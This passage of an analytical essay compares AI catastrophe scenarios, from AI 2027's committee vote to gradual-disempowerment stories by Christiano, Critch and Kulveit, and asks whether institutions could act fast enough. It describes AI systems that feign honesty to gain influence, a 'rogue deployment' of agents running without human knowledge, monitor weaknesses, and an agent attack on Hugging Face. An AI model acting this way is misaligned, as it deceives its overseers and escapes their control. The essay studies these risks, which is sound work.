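| Strong determinism (Barnett and colleagues) | Another company builds it | Another country builds it, perhaps later | Hardly ever, except to change the timing |
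| Soft determinism (Heilbroner) | The market rewards a competitor | Fails unless the public has built strong means of control | While people are building those means |
| Momentum (Hughes) | Staff, investors and customers resist | Can succeed by pressing on money, law, energy and chips together | While the system is young |
| Social shaping (Pinch and Bijker; MacKenzie) | Succeeds only if other groups stop wanting the product | Can succeed by changing what the armed forces and other buyers ask for | Before those groups settle on a design |
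| Path dependence (Arthur, David) | Loses customers to the technology that is ahead | Small taxes or subsidies fail, and very large ones may work | In the first few adoptions |
| Collingridge's dilemma | Finds it easy early on, but has little evidence to justify it | Has the evidence only when stopping is expensive | Early, if people keep their decisions reversible |
| Competition (Dafoe) | Rivals overtake the company | Rivals overtake the country unless they stop too | When rivals can make and enforce an agreement |

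No account in the table rules out a president succeeding, but in most of them the president would have to do far more than give an order. An executive has worse prospects, because in nearly every account somebody else steps in. The failed dismissal of Sam Altman fits Hughes's account particularly well, because the staff and Microsoft had too much invested in the company as it was.

Most of the accounts also place the best opportunity to steer a technology early, often before the people involved know they are choosing anything important. The vote in *AI 2027* comes late by this standard. By October 2027, earlier decisions by many people have put the chips, the investors, the training method and the race with DeepCent in place. Hughes or Collingridge would probably have set the branch point several years before.

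But the committee is voting on whether to shelve one system, not on whether to stop AI. Agent-4 is only weeks or months old, nobody outside OpenBrain uses it, and it has a working predecessor. It is young even if the industry isn't, so the same accounts allow the committee a real choice about it. They do cast doubt on whether that choice would last, with DeepCent so close behind. The slowdown ending partly answers this doubt with its merger of American companies and its treaty with China, since the vote alone would have gained only a little time.

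Scenario writers can also point to the possible speed of AI development. The safety bicycle took 19 years to become standard, and QWERTY took about 30 to beat its main rivals. If AI does years of research in a few months, a system may be easy to change only for a very short time, possibly while only a few insiders know it exists.

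## AI disaster stories in which nobody decides

Some writers on AI risk think the danger doesn't depend on a few insiders. They have written agentless scenarios, in which no single person or choice causes the disaster. Millions of people make ordinary decisions, such as buying software, cutting costs or following good advice, and together they lose control of the world.

### Getting what people measure

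Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like* in 2019. He expected a slow loss of control, possibly followed by a sudden breakdown. He doubted that the danger would be a malicious machine that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone.

The slow loss happens because some goals are much easier to measure than others. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work, but trial and error is little use for helping Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. Likewise, a police force can measure a fall in reported crimes more easily than a fall in actual crime.

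Machine learning works by trial and error on an enormous scale, so it helps people far more with goals they can measure than with those they can't. At first this is an improvement. Companies that use AI to increase profits mostly do it by giving customers what they want, but eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. The police reduce complaints by hiding their failures and making people feel safe. Investors try to use their growing profits to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they are succeeding.

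People notice the early failures and choose better measures. As the systems become more complicated, finding a better measure becomes too hard for people, so they give that job to AI too, and that AI also needs a measurable target. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

Christiano doubted that people would ever agree on a moment when things had gone wrong. They really would get richer for a while, and intellectuals could reasonably argue about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. In *AI 2027*, the leaked safety memo provides such a moment.

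The sudden breakdown comes instead from how developers select AI systems. They keep the ones that score well in training, and a system that seeks influence will score well because behaving well gets people to rely on it. If developers favour systems that seem honest, they also favour those that are good at seeming honest. These systems might do useful work for years, until society depends on them so heavily that it couldn't recover if many failed together. Christiano thought the failure would probably begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems would go wrong and the disruption would make others fail. It could also happen without any visible disaster, if military leaders gave an order and the automated forces didn't carry it out.

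Careful management might not prevent such a disaster. If people stop every small failure early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would justify an expensive response.

### Companies that can't stop alone

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, gave competition a larger role in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that several powerful AI systems or organisations exist at once.

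In Critch's main story, software companies start selling AI that can do a manager's job. Companies that use it work faster and negotiate better, so their competitors have to use it too. The most automated companies, in industries such as mining, construction and electricity, begin trading mainly with one another, and within a few years they can operate without outside help. They replace their staff, who get generous retirement packages. People enjoy plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can show a court that the companies are doing harm. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies are still serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

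Critch then retold the story with different people doing different things, and humanity dies out in every version. In one, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate instead of falling behind, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the automated companies, and the strict countries relax their rules or decline.

Critch wrote several versions of a story to show how little each decision would change. Every added detail makes a story less probable, and the versions partly deal with this problem by showing which details Critch thinks don't matter. Kokotajlo and colleagues, by contrast, wrote two endings to show how much one decision could change.

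Critch compared the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. People also take turns at the front, so the group will probably arrive whoever is leading. He called this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He urged researchers to look beyond "the default 'cast' of agents" in their stories about the future.

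One company would achieve little by refusing to automate its management. Suppose 100 companies each supply 1% of a market. A company with human managers spends $100 to make each item, and an automated company spends $80. Competition brings the price down to $85, so a company that keeps its managers loses $15 on every sale. It closes, and the other 99 take its customers. If a law required all 100 to keep human managers, the price would stay a little above $100 and none of them would lose money by obeying. But automated companies in a country without that law could still undersell them.

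Critch's process can also be fast. In his "flash war", two countries each promise to destroy the other if they detect an attack, and one country's detection system malfunctions. Everyone dies, whether a machine orders the retaliation or an officer does so under instructions. More reliable detectors would make this less likely, but the danger also comes from the countries' decision to deter each other with threats.

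However, competition alone doesn't explain the ending of the main story. An automated company that faithfully served its shareholders could be just as efficient as one that didn't, so market pressure would remove people from management without necessarily turning production against them. Critch explains the ending by supposing that the companies' real objectives, which came from training, are opaque and no longer match what people want. His story therefore also depends on misaligned AI, though the misalignment is spread across thousands of companies.

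### How people become unnecessary

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues tried to show that people could lose control even without that assumption. A version appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. One of the five colleagues, the computer scientist David Duvenaud, used to lead a team at Anthropic.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people for two reasons. People control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, so they have to keep enough people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. AI could end that need, and voting and buying might then achieve much less.

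Companies need workers, and workers spend their wages, so companies profit by making what people want. Once AI does most jobs better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers lose business to those that don't. Wages fall, and people's spending shrinks as a share of the economy. Companies increasingly produce for other automated companies and for governments. Workers also lose the power to strike.

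Until now, culture has depended on people to create ideas and pass them on, which put some limit on how far ideas could spread if they harmed the people who held them. AI can now write, make films, give advice and keep people company. If it produces most of what people see and hear, that limit weakens. According to *Memetic Capture* (2026), people may not notice the change. Somebody who loses a job knows it, but culture forms the preferences people use to judge culture, so somebody whose wishes have changed may feel no loss. If nobody objects to the change, elections and boycotts can't correct it.

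A state needs people to pay taxes, run its offices and serve in its army, which gives them some influence even without elections. The Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd refused to keep firing on crowds. A government that got its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have less reason to fear its citizens. They could still vote, but the politicians they elected might rely on AI to recommend, write and interpret laws.

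People usually defend themselves in one of these areas by using their strength in another. Workers who lose wages can vote for a party that taxes profits, and citizens whose government ignores them can fund an opposition, publish criticism or strike. But if AI took most jobs first, people would depend on the state for an income just as the state stopped depending on them. They would have less money for campaigns and newspapers, while AI companies would have more. If AI-made media also persuaded voters that handing over decisions to AI is progress, the election that might have protected their income could produce a government that automates faster. If people still had enough strength in one area, though, they could use it to repair the others.

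Subramanyam Sahoo describes another mechanism in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026). Officials delegate to AI because people are slower. They then lose the skills they no longer use, so they delegate more, until they could not resist even if they wanted to.

People can hand over decisions without losing control, as they have always done with doctors, civil servants and managers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts it as a loss of control only if people lose their influence over important decisions and permanently lose any realistic way to regain it. By this test, a country that let AI run its tax system would lose control only if it could no longer change the rules or take the job back.

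### Would obedient AI prevent it?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson, who has studied how a small group could use AI to seize power, doubts that people would lose power in this way if AI systems did what they were told. He finds the story convincing only when it involves misaligned AI or a few people concentrating power in their own hands. He guesses that the other versions are about a tenth as likely as a catastrophe from either of those causes.

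Davidson thinks people with obedient AI could have it invest their money as skilfully as anyone else's, and leaders who saw their own power slipping could change the goals of government AI. He also thinks handing decisions to a well-aligned AI could be good, because people are often selfish and incompetent. In his view, society could deal with many problems as they appeared.

Members of Kulveit's group answered that investment income would be less secure than wages. Somebody who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but somebody who lives entirely on investments might. They also asked who a government's AI would obey. If it obeyed the institution, elected leaders might end up approving whatever it proposed. If it obeyed the president personally, the country would be close to a dictatorship. One of them pointed out that Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, though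 the King has little say in how the government spends them.

A reader replied that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II lost his throne, the American colonies fought a war and the French executed Louis XVI. This is a good objection to using monarchy as an example of slow, unnoticed decline, and it suggests that a gradual loss of power could include violent crises in which particular leaders matter a lot.

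Neither side has shown that it is right about AI, but the dispute affects who the main characters of a scenario should be. If Davidson is right, a gradual loss of control would mostly result from misaligned systems and ambitious insiders, the main characters of *AI 2027*. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that people could lose control of society even if a committee gave its AI perfect instructions.

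Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's institutions serve people fairly well, but another critique, *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that they stopped doing so before AI arrived. It cites a 2014 study by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, who examined 1,779 policy questions and found that when most Americans disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority usually lost. It also reports that the share of American adults in the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Other political scientists dispute Gilens and Page's reading, partly because rich and middle-income Americans agree on most issues. If *Preconditions* is right, ordinary people have less influence to lose, and existing elites matter more, than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

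### Decisive and accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh named the two kinds of story in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined an existential catastrophe as a "single decisive event". An accumulative risk consists of many smaller harms that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

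Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake news and surveillance have destroyed trust, and hackers can get into ordinary household devices. Then a cyberattack cuts the power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too distrusted and too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

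Somebody presumably launches the cyberattack, but isn't the main cause of the disaster. A healthier society would have survived the blackout, and a society this weak might have collapsed after a bank failure or an epidemic instead. Readers who looked only at the last event would blame the attackers and miss fifteen years of decisions by employers, regulators and voters.

Kasirzadeh anticipates the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that modern societies are far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when an outbreak in one place disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains why a collapse could spread around the world better than it explains why nobody would recover.

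### Everyone takes part

In these stories, customers, managers, investors, officials and voters help cause the disaster, but nobody chooses it. The heads of AI companies still appear, but Critch's anxious board members only react to events. *AI 2027* is nearly the opposite, since a committee makes the decisions and the public reacts to them.

A vote like OpenBrain's wouldn't prevent these disasters. If ten people in Critch's world voted to stop one company, its rivals would take its customers. In Christiano's world, they could vote to give the police a better target, but the new target would fail later. A legislature could do more than a company, but it would have to keep making good decisions for decades, using information and advice that increasingly came from AI.

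These stories also weaken the idea that scenario writers focus on a few insiders because of where they have worked. Christiano worked at OpenAI and Duvenaud at Anthropic, yet neither put a company's leaders at the centre. Their assumption that many people would be using powerful AI probably matters more. Christiano himself wrote that his expectations would "look more like the caricature" if AI advanced fast enough.

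### Objections to agentless stories

Saying that nobody decides can hide people who could have acted together. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes this complaint about Kasirzadeh and about Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks both stories treat people as onlookers while technology changes society around them. In both, feedback only makes the danger worse.

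History suggests that people would resist. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike and won rules on the use of AI. Jedlička expects conflict between people whose living depends on AI and people who have lost work or freedom to it. The second group might include many skilled professionals, who are better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because Europe has stronger protections for workers and China has tighter political control. People might react before advanced AI arrives, because they act on what they expect. Bank customers, for example, can cause a bank to fail by wrongly believing that it will.

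Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect automated security forces to contain it. That is plausible once such forces exist, but governments would have to build them while they still needed human soldiers, taxpayers and voters. Resistance would be most likely to work during that period. Even early protest can fail, as the machine-breakers' did, and a country that limits AI alone faces the competition that Critch described.

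Cooperation can fail even when everybody wants it, because rivals still have to divide the gains, as Friedman argued about *AI 2040*. A leader may also prefer a hundred years of wealth and power to a future in which people keep control.

A second objection is that stories without a decision give readers nothing to do. *AI 2027* offers an obvious lesson, since an OpenBrain employee should write the memo and a committee member should vote to slow down. Someone who buys AI software for an insurance company learns from Critch mainly that refusing won't help. Critch anticipated such complaints and replied that people shouldn't need a solution before they admit a problem exists. His restaurant example contains a better answer, because persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

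Some legal scholars are more confident about this than Critch. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the remedies for most kinds of disempowerment are political and that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Kulveit and colleagues ask whether governments will still have reasons to respond to voters, even if people keep the right to vote.

Finally, a fast takeoff could happen before banks, courts and armies have replaced their staff with AI. Replacing them takes years even when the technology works, whereas the takeoff in *AI 2027* takes months. This is the strongest reason to think that insiders would matter more.

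### What each kind of story asks people to do

Christiano and Critch suggest different remedies from *AI 2027* because they blame different things.

| Story | Main remedy | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | Shelve one dangerous system, merge the leading companies, sign a treaty | A committee, the President, the Chinese leadership |
| *What failure looks like* | Learn to build AI that does what people intend, and depend less on machines that could fail together | Researchers and AI companies, and everyone who relies on automation |
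| Critch | Reduce competitive pressure and create ways for rivals to cooperate | Whole industries, their regulators, and several countries at once |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Measure how much influence people still have, tax AI revenue, limit AI's role in important decisions, strengthen democracy | Legislatures, statistical offices, courts and voters |
| Kasirzadeh | Have separate regulators watch each part of society and share warnings, with central oversight of the most advanced AI | Many regulators, plus an international body |

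Critch and Kasirzadeh both say the two approaches complement each other. Kasirzadeh compares controlling the most advanced AI to nuclear non-proliferation, and monitoring smaller harms to how financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. Critch thinks people should both give individual AI systems better aims and make the competition between them less severe.

The remedies can conflict, though. Merging the leading companies makes it easier to stop one system but removes many of the independent bodies that Kulveit and colleagues would want to strengthen. Thousands of independent companies, however, would be much harder to stop in an emergency.

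The timing of safeguards also differs in these stories. Measuring human influence would help only if governments began before people had lost much of it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adds that, because no single system causes a gradual loss of control, much of the protection has to come after companies release AI, from managing how society adopts it and making sure people can still meet their basic needs.

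### Rival stories or successive stages

The two kinds of story can mostly be combined as stages, in either order. Gradual dependence could prepare the way for a sudden takeover. Christiano described this sequence, in which influence-seeking systems behave well until society can't manage without them. A misaligned AI could seize power much more easily from a government that already used AI for its police, army and advice.

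A gradual loss of control could also follow a crisis that people handled well. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, calls it the baseline outcome "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", even if AI obeys its users. The AI Futures Project's scenarios come close to this. Even the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and the hopeful story of *AI 2040* finish with AI systems making the largest decisions.

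Failures that nobody decides on can also happen inside a company that holds all the power. Christiano thought that in a fast takeoff the same basic problems would occur within an AI laboratory instead of across the world. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may have been a small example, if nobody at OpenAI ever faced a decision about the whole problem.

The stories conflict about how much one good decision could achieve. Kokotajlo and colleagues treat the vote on Agent-4 as the difference between survival and extinction. Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect the same pressure not to fall behind to return the next month with another system. Both views could be right about different periods, because a vote can prevent one disaster without removing the pressures that would cause the next.

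Which danger comes first depends mainly on whether AI becomes superhuman before or after ordinary institutions come to rely on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts an intermediate period in which people compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. Millions of employers, officials and voters will make the important choices if that period lasts for decades, but most of them will hardly have begun to if it lasts for months.

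## Whether speed and secrecy leave others time to act

A takeoff of months would give everyone outside the AI companies little time to object, and people can't respond to what they don't know about. Speed mainly shuts out legislatures and courts, which usually need months to act. Investors, journalists and foreign governments can react in days, but only to what they can see, so secrecy is the main obstacle for them. *AI 2027* describes a scenario with both speed and secrecy.

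### The calendar in *AI 2027*

In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, Agent-4 arrives in September 2027, and the leaked memo, the subpoenas, the new Oversight Committee and its vote all follow in October. By then Agent-4 is making a year's worth of progress in AI algorithms every week. If an institution takes a month to respond, Agent-4 has meanwhile made what would have been more than four years of progress at the old pace.

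In AI 2027, voters have the least chance to act. Americans hold national elections in November of even-numbered years, so none falls between the leak and the end of 2027, when it is already too late. Congress can hold hearings in that time but would struggle to pass a law. The White House can act because it only needs to amend a contract it has had with OpenBrain since 2026. Only the company and the government are parties to that contract, so using the quickest legal tool leaves the decision to them.

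OpenBrain's secrecy has kept other people out since long before October. The company had promised to share its models with Britain's AI Security Institute before deploying them, but it counts only external releases as deployment, so the institute never sees the best ones. The executives treat the danger of AI that speeds up AI research as a reason not to tell the public about it. Rival American companies call for immediate regulation in July, but OpenBrain already has the President's support. Investors react quickly, but to Agent-3-mini, a smaller model that OpenBrain releases. They pour money into start-ups, and the stock market is booming a month before Agent-4 appears.

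### How long institutions took in 2026

Congress moved slowly on AI in 2026. At an April roundtable, members of a House subcommittee raised concerns about chatbots handling sensitive government data and AI systems refusing military orders, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office. By June the House had a bill on frontier AI, but Hashim, in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, expected it to stall because Democrats didn't want to give Republicans a victory before the midterms, and Republican leaders reportedly had doubts too.

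In September Semafor reported that only one bill had a chance of passing before 2027, a draft by Senators Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. Nobody had introduced it yet, though AI companies and campaign groups were already commenting on the unpublished text. Common Dreams reported that Paul Williams, who runs the Center for Public Enterprise, complained that the Senate committee responsible for technology had no AI hearings scheduled for the next four months. That is almost half the length of the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

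Individual senators made time to hear about AI's dangers. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* reports that Sanders arranged a one-hour session for 16 September. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later.

Courts and regulators also took months. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military wouldn't use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the label on 25 September 2026, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood a month later, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer and was still demanding testimony in late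 October, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

The White House had a set of dates only about nine weeks after its accord with six companies, but the accord is voluntary and needed only seven signatures.

| Process | Time |
|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: from the first suspicions of Agent-4 to the vote | Weeks |
| *AI 2027*: China's distance behind OpenBrain | Two months |
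| White House accord to dated commitments | About nine weeks |
| Anthropic's request for a rehearing | Ruling unchanged after a month |
| Federal Trade Commission's inquiry | Began in the summer, unfinished in late October |
| Federal AI safety law | Roundtable in April, draft in September that nobody had introduced |

These are normal speeds, and institutions can act faster. Judges can block a decision within days if somebody asks them to. In March 2020 Congress passed a $2 trillion relief law two weeks after the President declared a national emergency over Covid-19. However, everybody could see the pandemic, and Congress already knew how to send out money, whereas OpenBrain's critics have neither a visible emergency nor a familiar remedy. Such an emergency might make Congress act, as the hospital deaths do in the 2026 story with several competing AIs.

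The durations partly support the scenario writers' focus on a few insiders, because most institutions could do little more than protest if a crisis lasted only weeks and stayed inside one company.

### The case for decades

The best-known argument that a crisis wouldn't unfold that way comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They distinguish inventing an AI method, building a product from it and getting people to use the product well. Different factors limit the speed of each step, and they expect the last to take decades.

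Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for measured productivity. Gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines, reorganised the work and changed how they hired and trained people. Software reaches users much faster than a dynamo did, but people still have to change how they work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then.

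Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly relying on the diagnosis it was supposed to make. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because safety limited how much each version could learn on real roads. Regulators also had time to intervene. They took away Cruise's licence, which Narayanan and Kapoor think was a big part of why it fell behind Waymo, a more careful rival.

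In this account, factory owners, doctors, regulators and customers decide the outcome over time, so no small committee could settle it.

Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds even if AI methods improve arbitrarily fast, since they think the risks come mainly from deployment. *AI 2027* directly challenges that reasoning, because its Agent-4 only has to be good at AI research inside one company that is eager to use it, without having to satisfy a hospital or a regulator.

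The argument that AI will spread slowly is stronger against the next part of *AI 2027*. In the race ending, cabinet officials and military leaders can consult Agent-5 by December 2027, and almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. Within a few months it is a trusted adviser to most senior officials. Past technologies give no reason to expect governments to change that quickly. But Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, and the officials in *AI 2027* hurry because they fear a military rival.

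Slow government can also leave decisions to a few people. In a May 2026 essay for their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan warn against "extraordinary" interventions, which restrict companies before harm has occurred, put the burden on toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypass normal procedure through emergency declarations and executive orders. They think a sluggish federal government makes such measures tempting. If they are right, Congress's delays would hand decisions to the President even if AI advanced at a moderate pace.

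### The case for months, and its record so far

The AI Futures Project thinks the history of past technologies will soon stop being a guide to AI. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting systems will overcome the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked some of the group's dated predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at about 65% of the speed in *AI 2027*. In mid-2025, the best score on a test of fixing real software bugs was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. By August 2026, with more data, the group had raised its estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%.

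*AI 2027*'s largest errors concern people outside the companies. In the scenario, the Chinese government starts merging its AI projects in mid-2026. The group's fuller grading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, says this seems not to have happened. It also calls public attention to AI the biggest error, because the survey the group had chosen to measure it showed no increase. If China were less determined, the best argument for keeping Agent-4 would be weaker, but a less worried public would also put less pressure on the committee to shelve it.

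The forecasters graded themselves, though they published their predictions and results for others to check. More importantly, they have graded only predictions about the period before the takeoff. A good record on revenue and test scores shows that they can extend trends, but not that AI will go from automating programming to superintelligence in months.

Their forecasts of when that could start have moved earlier. Their milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of January 2030 for Lifland, November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2029 for Halstead. The forecasts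 are very uncertain, and Lifland leaves a 10% chance that the milestone will arrive after October 2070.

The simplest version of the August method uses only three numbers. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, that the excess over normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model adds other effects, such as AI speeding up its own development.

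The forecast depends heavily on the starting speed-up, and the evidence for that number is poor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, found in a study that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic staff estimated their average speed-up at four times in April 2026, which was probably too high. With the other two numbers unchanged, the Automated Coder would arrive in about September 2027 if the starting speed-up is four, and in about May 2029 if it is 1.2.

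The number of people who could take part in decisions depends more on the time from automated programming to superintelligence than on when that period starts. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of that time was about one year and Lifland's was about two. In August, the group began counting the time needed to train a new model before any improvement takes effect, which made very fast takeoffs less likely in its forecasts. A two-year period would always include an American national election, but a one-year period would include one only about half the time.

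Lifland and colleagues also made clear in August that their forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The forecasts therefore estimate how much time other people would have to act if nobody used that time.

### Whether a company could do it in private

The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with Narayanan, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini. All six agree that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, but faster and more cheaply. They also agree that the world would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

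The two sides disagree about whether a company can build such a system in its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI would have to learn from use in the real world, which would limit how fast it improves. Kokotajlo's side expects rapid progress once AI fully automates AI research. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also identifies the need for real-world learning as central to the case for slow progress.

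This disagreement matters for secrecy as well as speed. If AI improves only through wide use, a company can't get far ahead in private, because it needs customers, who will notice what the product can do. But if AI can improve itself with only chips and researchers, a few hundred employees might be the only people who know. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves this kind of self-improvement.

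Some evidence already supports the focus on laboratories. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The company says that AI can't yet design its own successor unaided, but could do so before most institutions are ready. These are the company's own figures, and more code doesn't mean equally faster research. Even so, both camps agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and that governments should watch for it.

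### What outsiders can see

AI companies already have models that the public never sees. In May and June 2026 OpenAI began a late stage of training on several research models that it didn't intend to release, according to *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*. METR has tested some companies' unreleased systems. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR judged that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that cooperated, and one tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing an evil version of its model, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*.

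The attack on Hugging Face was a harder test of outside access. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. A reader pointed out in the LessWrong discussion of the report that OpenAI had planned for only two days, but invited them back twice when the first data proved inadequate. The investigators wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They published on 26 August, 38 days after the activity on 19 July that finally alerted OpenAI.

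This was quick by the standards of Congress, but it would have used up more than half of OpenBrain's lead over DeepCent. Other reviews took longer. Anthropic published a risk report in August 2026, and on 5 November, at least nine weeks later, METR published its review of the section on automated research. In October METR also reported that a three-week test had found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Managers inside a company may therefore not see everything their AI systems do.

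Since then, access has become more regular. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

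*AI 2027* has no embedded reviewers, and the public learns about Agent-4 only because an employee breaks the rules. Such reviewers could have raised the alarm openly, but they have no vote on what the company does, and a two-month delay could make their warning useless.

Sometimes secrecy protects the public. In early December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that the companies had restricted access to some of their findings and had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography that they said posed no immediate threat. The *New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team, but the statement announced no pause. Two companies and an intelligence agency were thus deciding who could know about flaws in systems that everybody uses.

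The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy keeps the number of decision-makers small only until rivals make the same discoveries.

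### Signs that outsiders have more or less time

The joint essay in Asterisk says its writers were working on measures that would show which future is arriving. Their arguments and the events of 2026 already suggest several such measures.

| What to watch | Less time for outsiders | More time for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up programmers | The excess keeps doubling every five months or faster | Growth stalls on tasks that AI still does badly |
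| How AI improves | Companies make large advances using models they never release | Each advance depends on wide use by customers |
| Outside reviews | Reports take longer than a rival needs to catch up | Reviewers publish within days |
| Law | Congress acts only after a crisis | Companies must report on internal models beforehand |
| Rivalry with China | The gap is small and neither side can verify a pause | The two governments can check each other's promises |

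Governments and companies could give outsiders more time and information to act. METR wants companies to log cases of AI misbehaviour and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing talks with China to agree guidelines for rapid AI progress and prepare ways of verifying them. *AI 2040* goes furthest, since its plan would provide both time and information by slowing research and making it public.

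A fall in public releases would be harder to interpret. A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous looks the same from outside as one that is hiding its lead. Reviewers embedded in the company could tell outsiders which it is doing, provided the company lets them publish in time for others to act.

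## Casting the deciding vote versus making the difference

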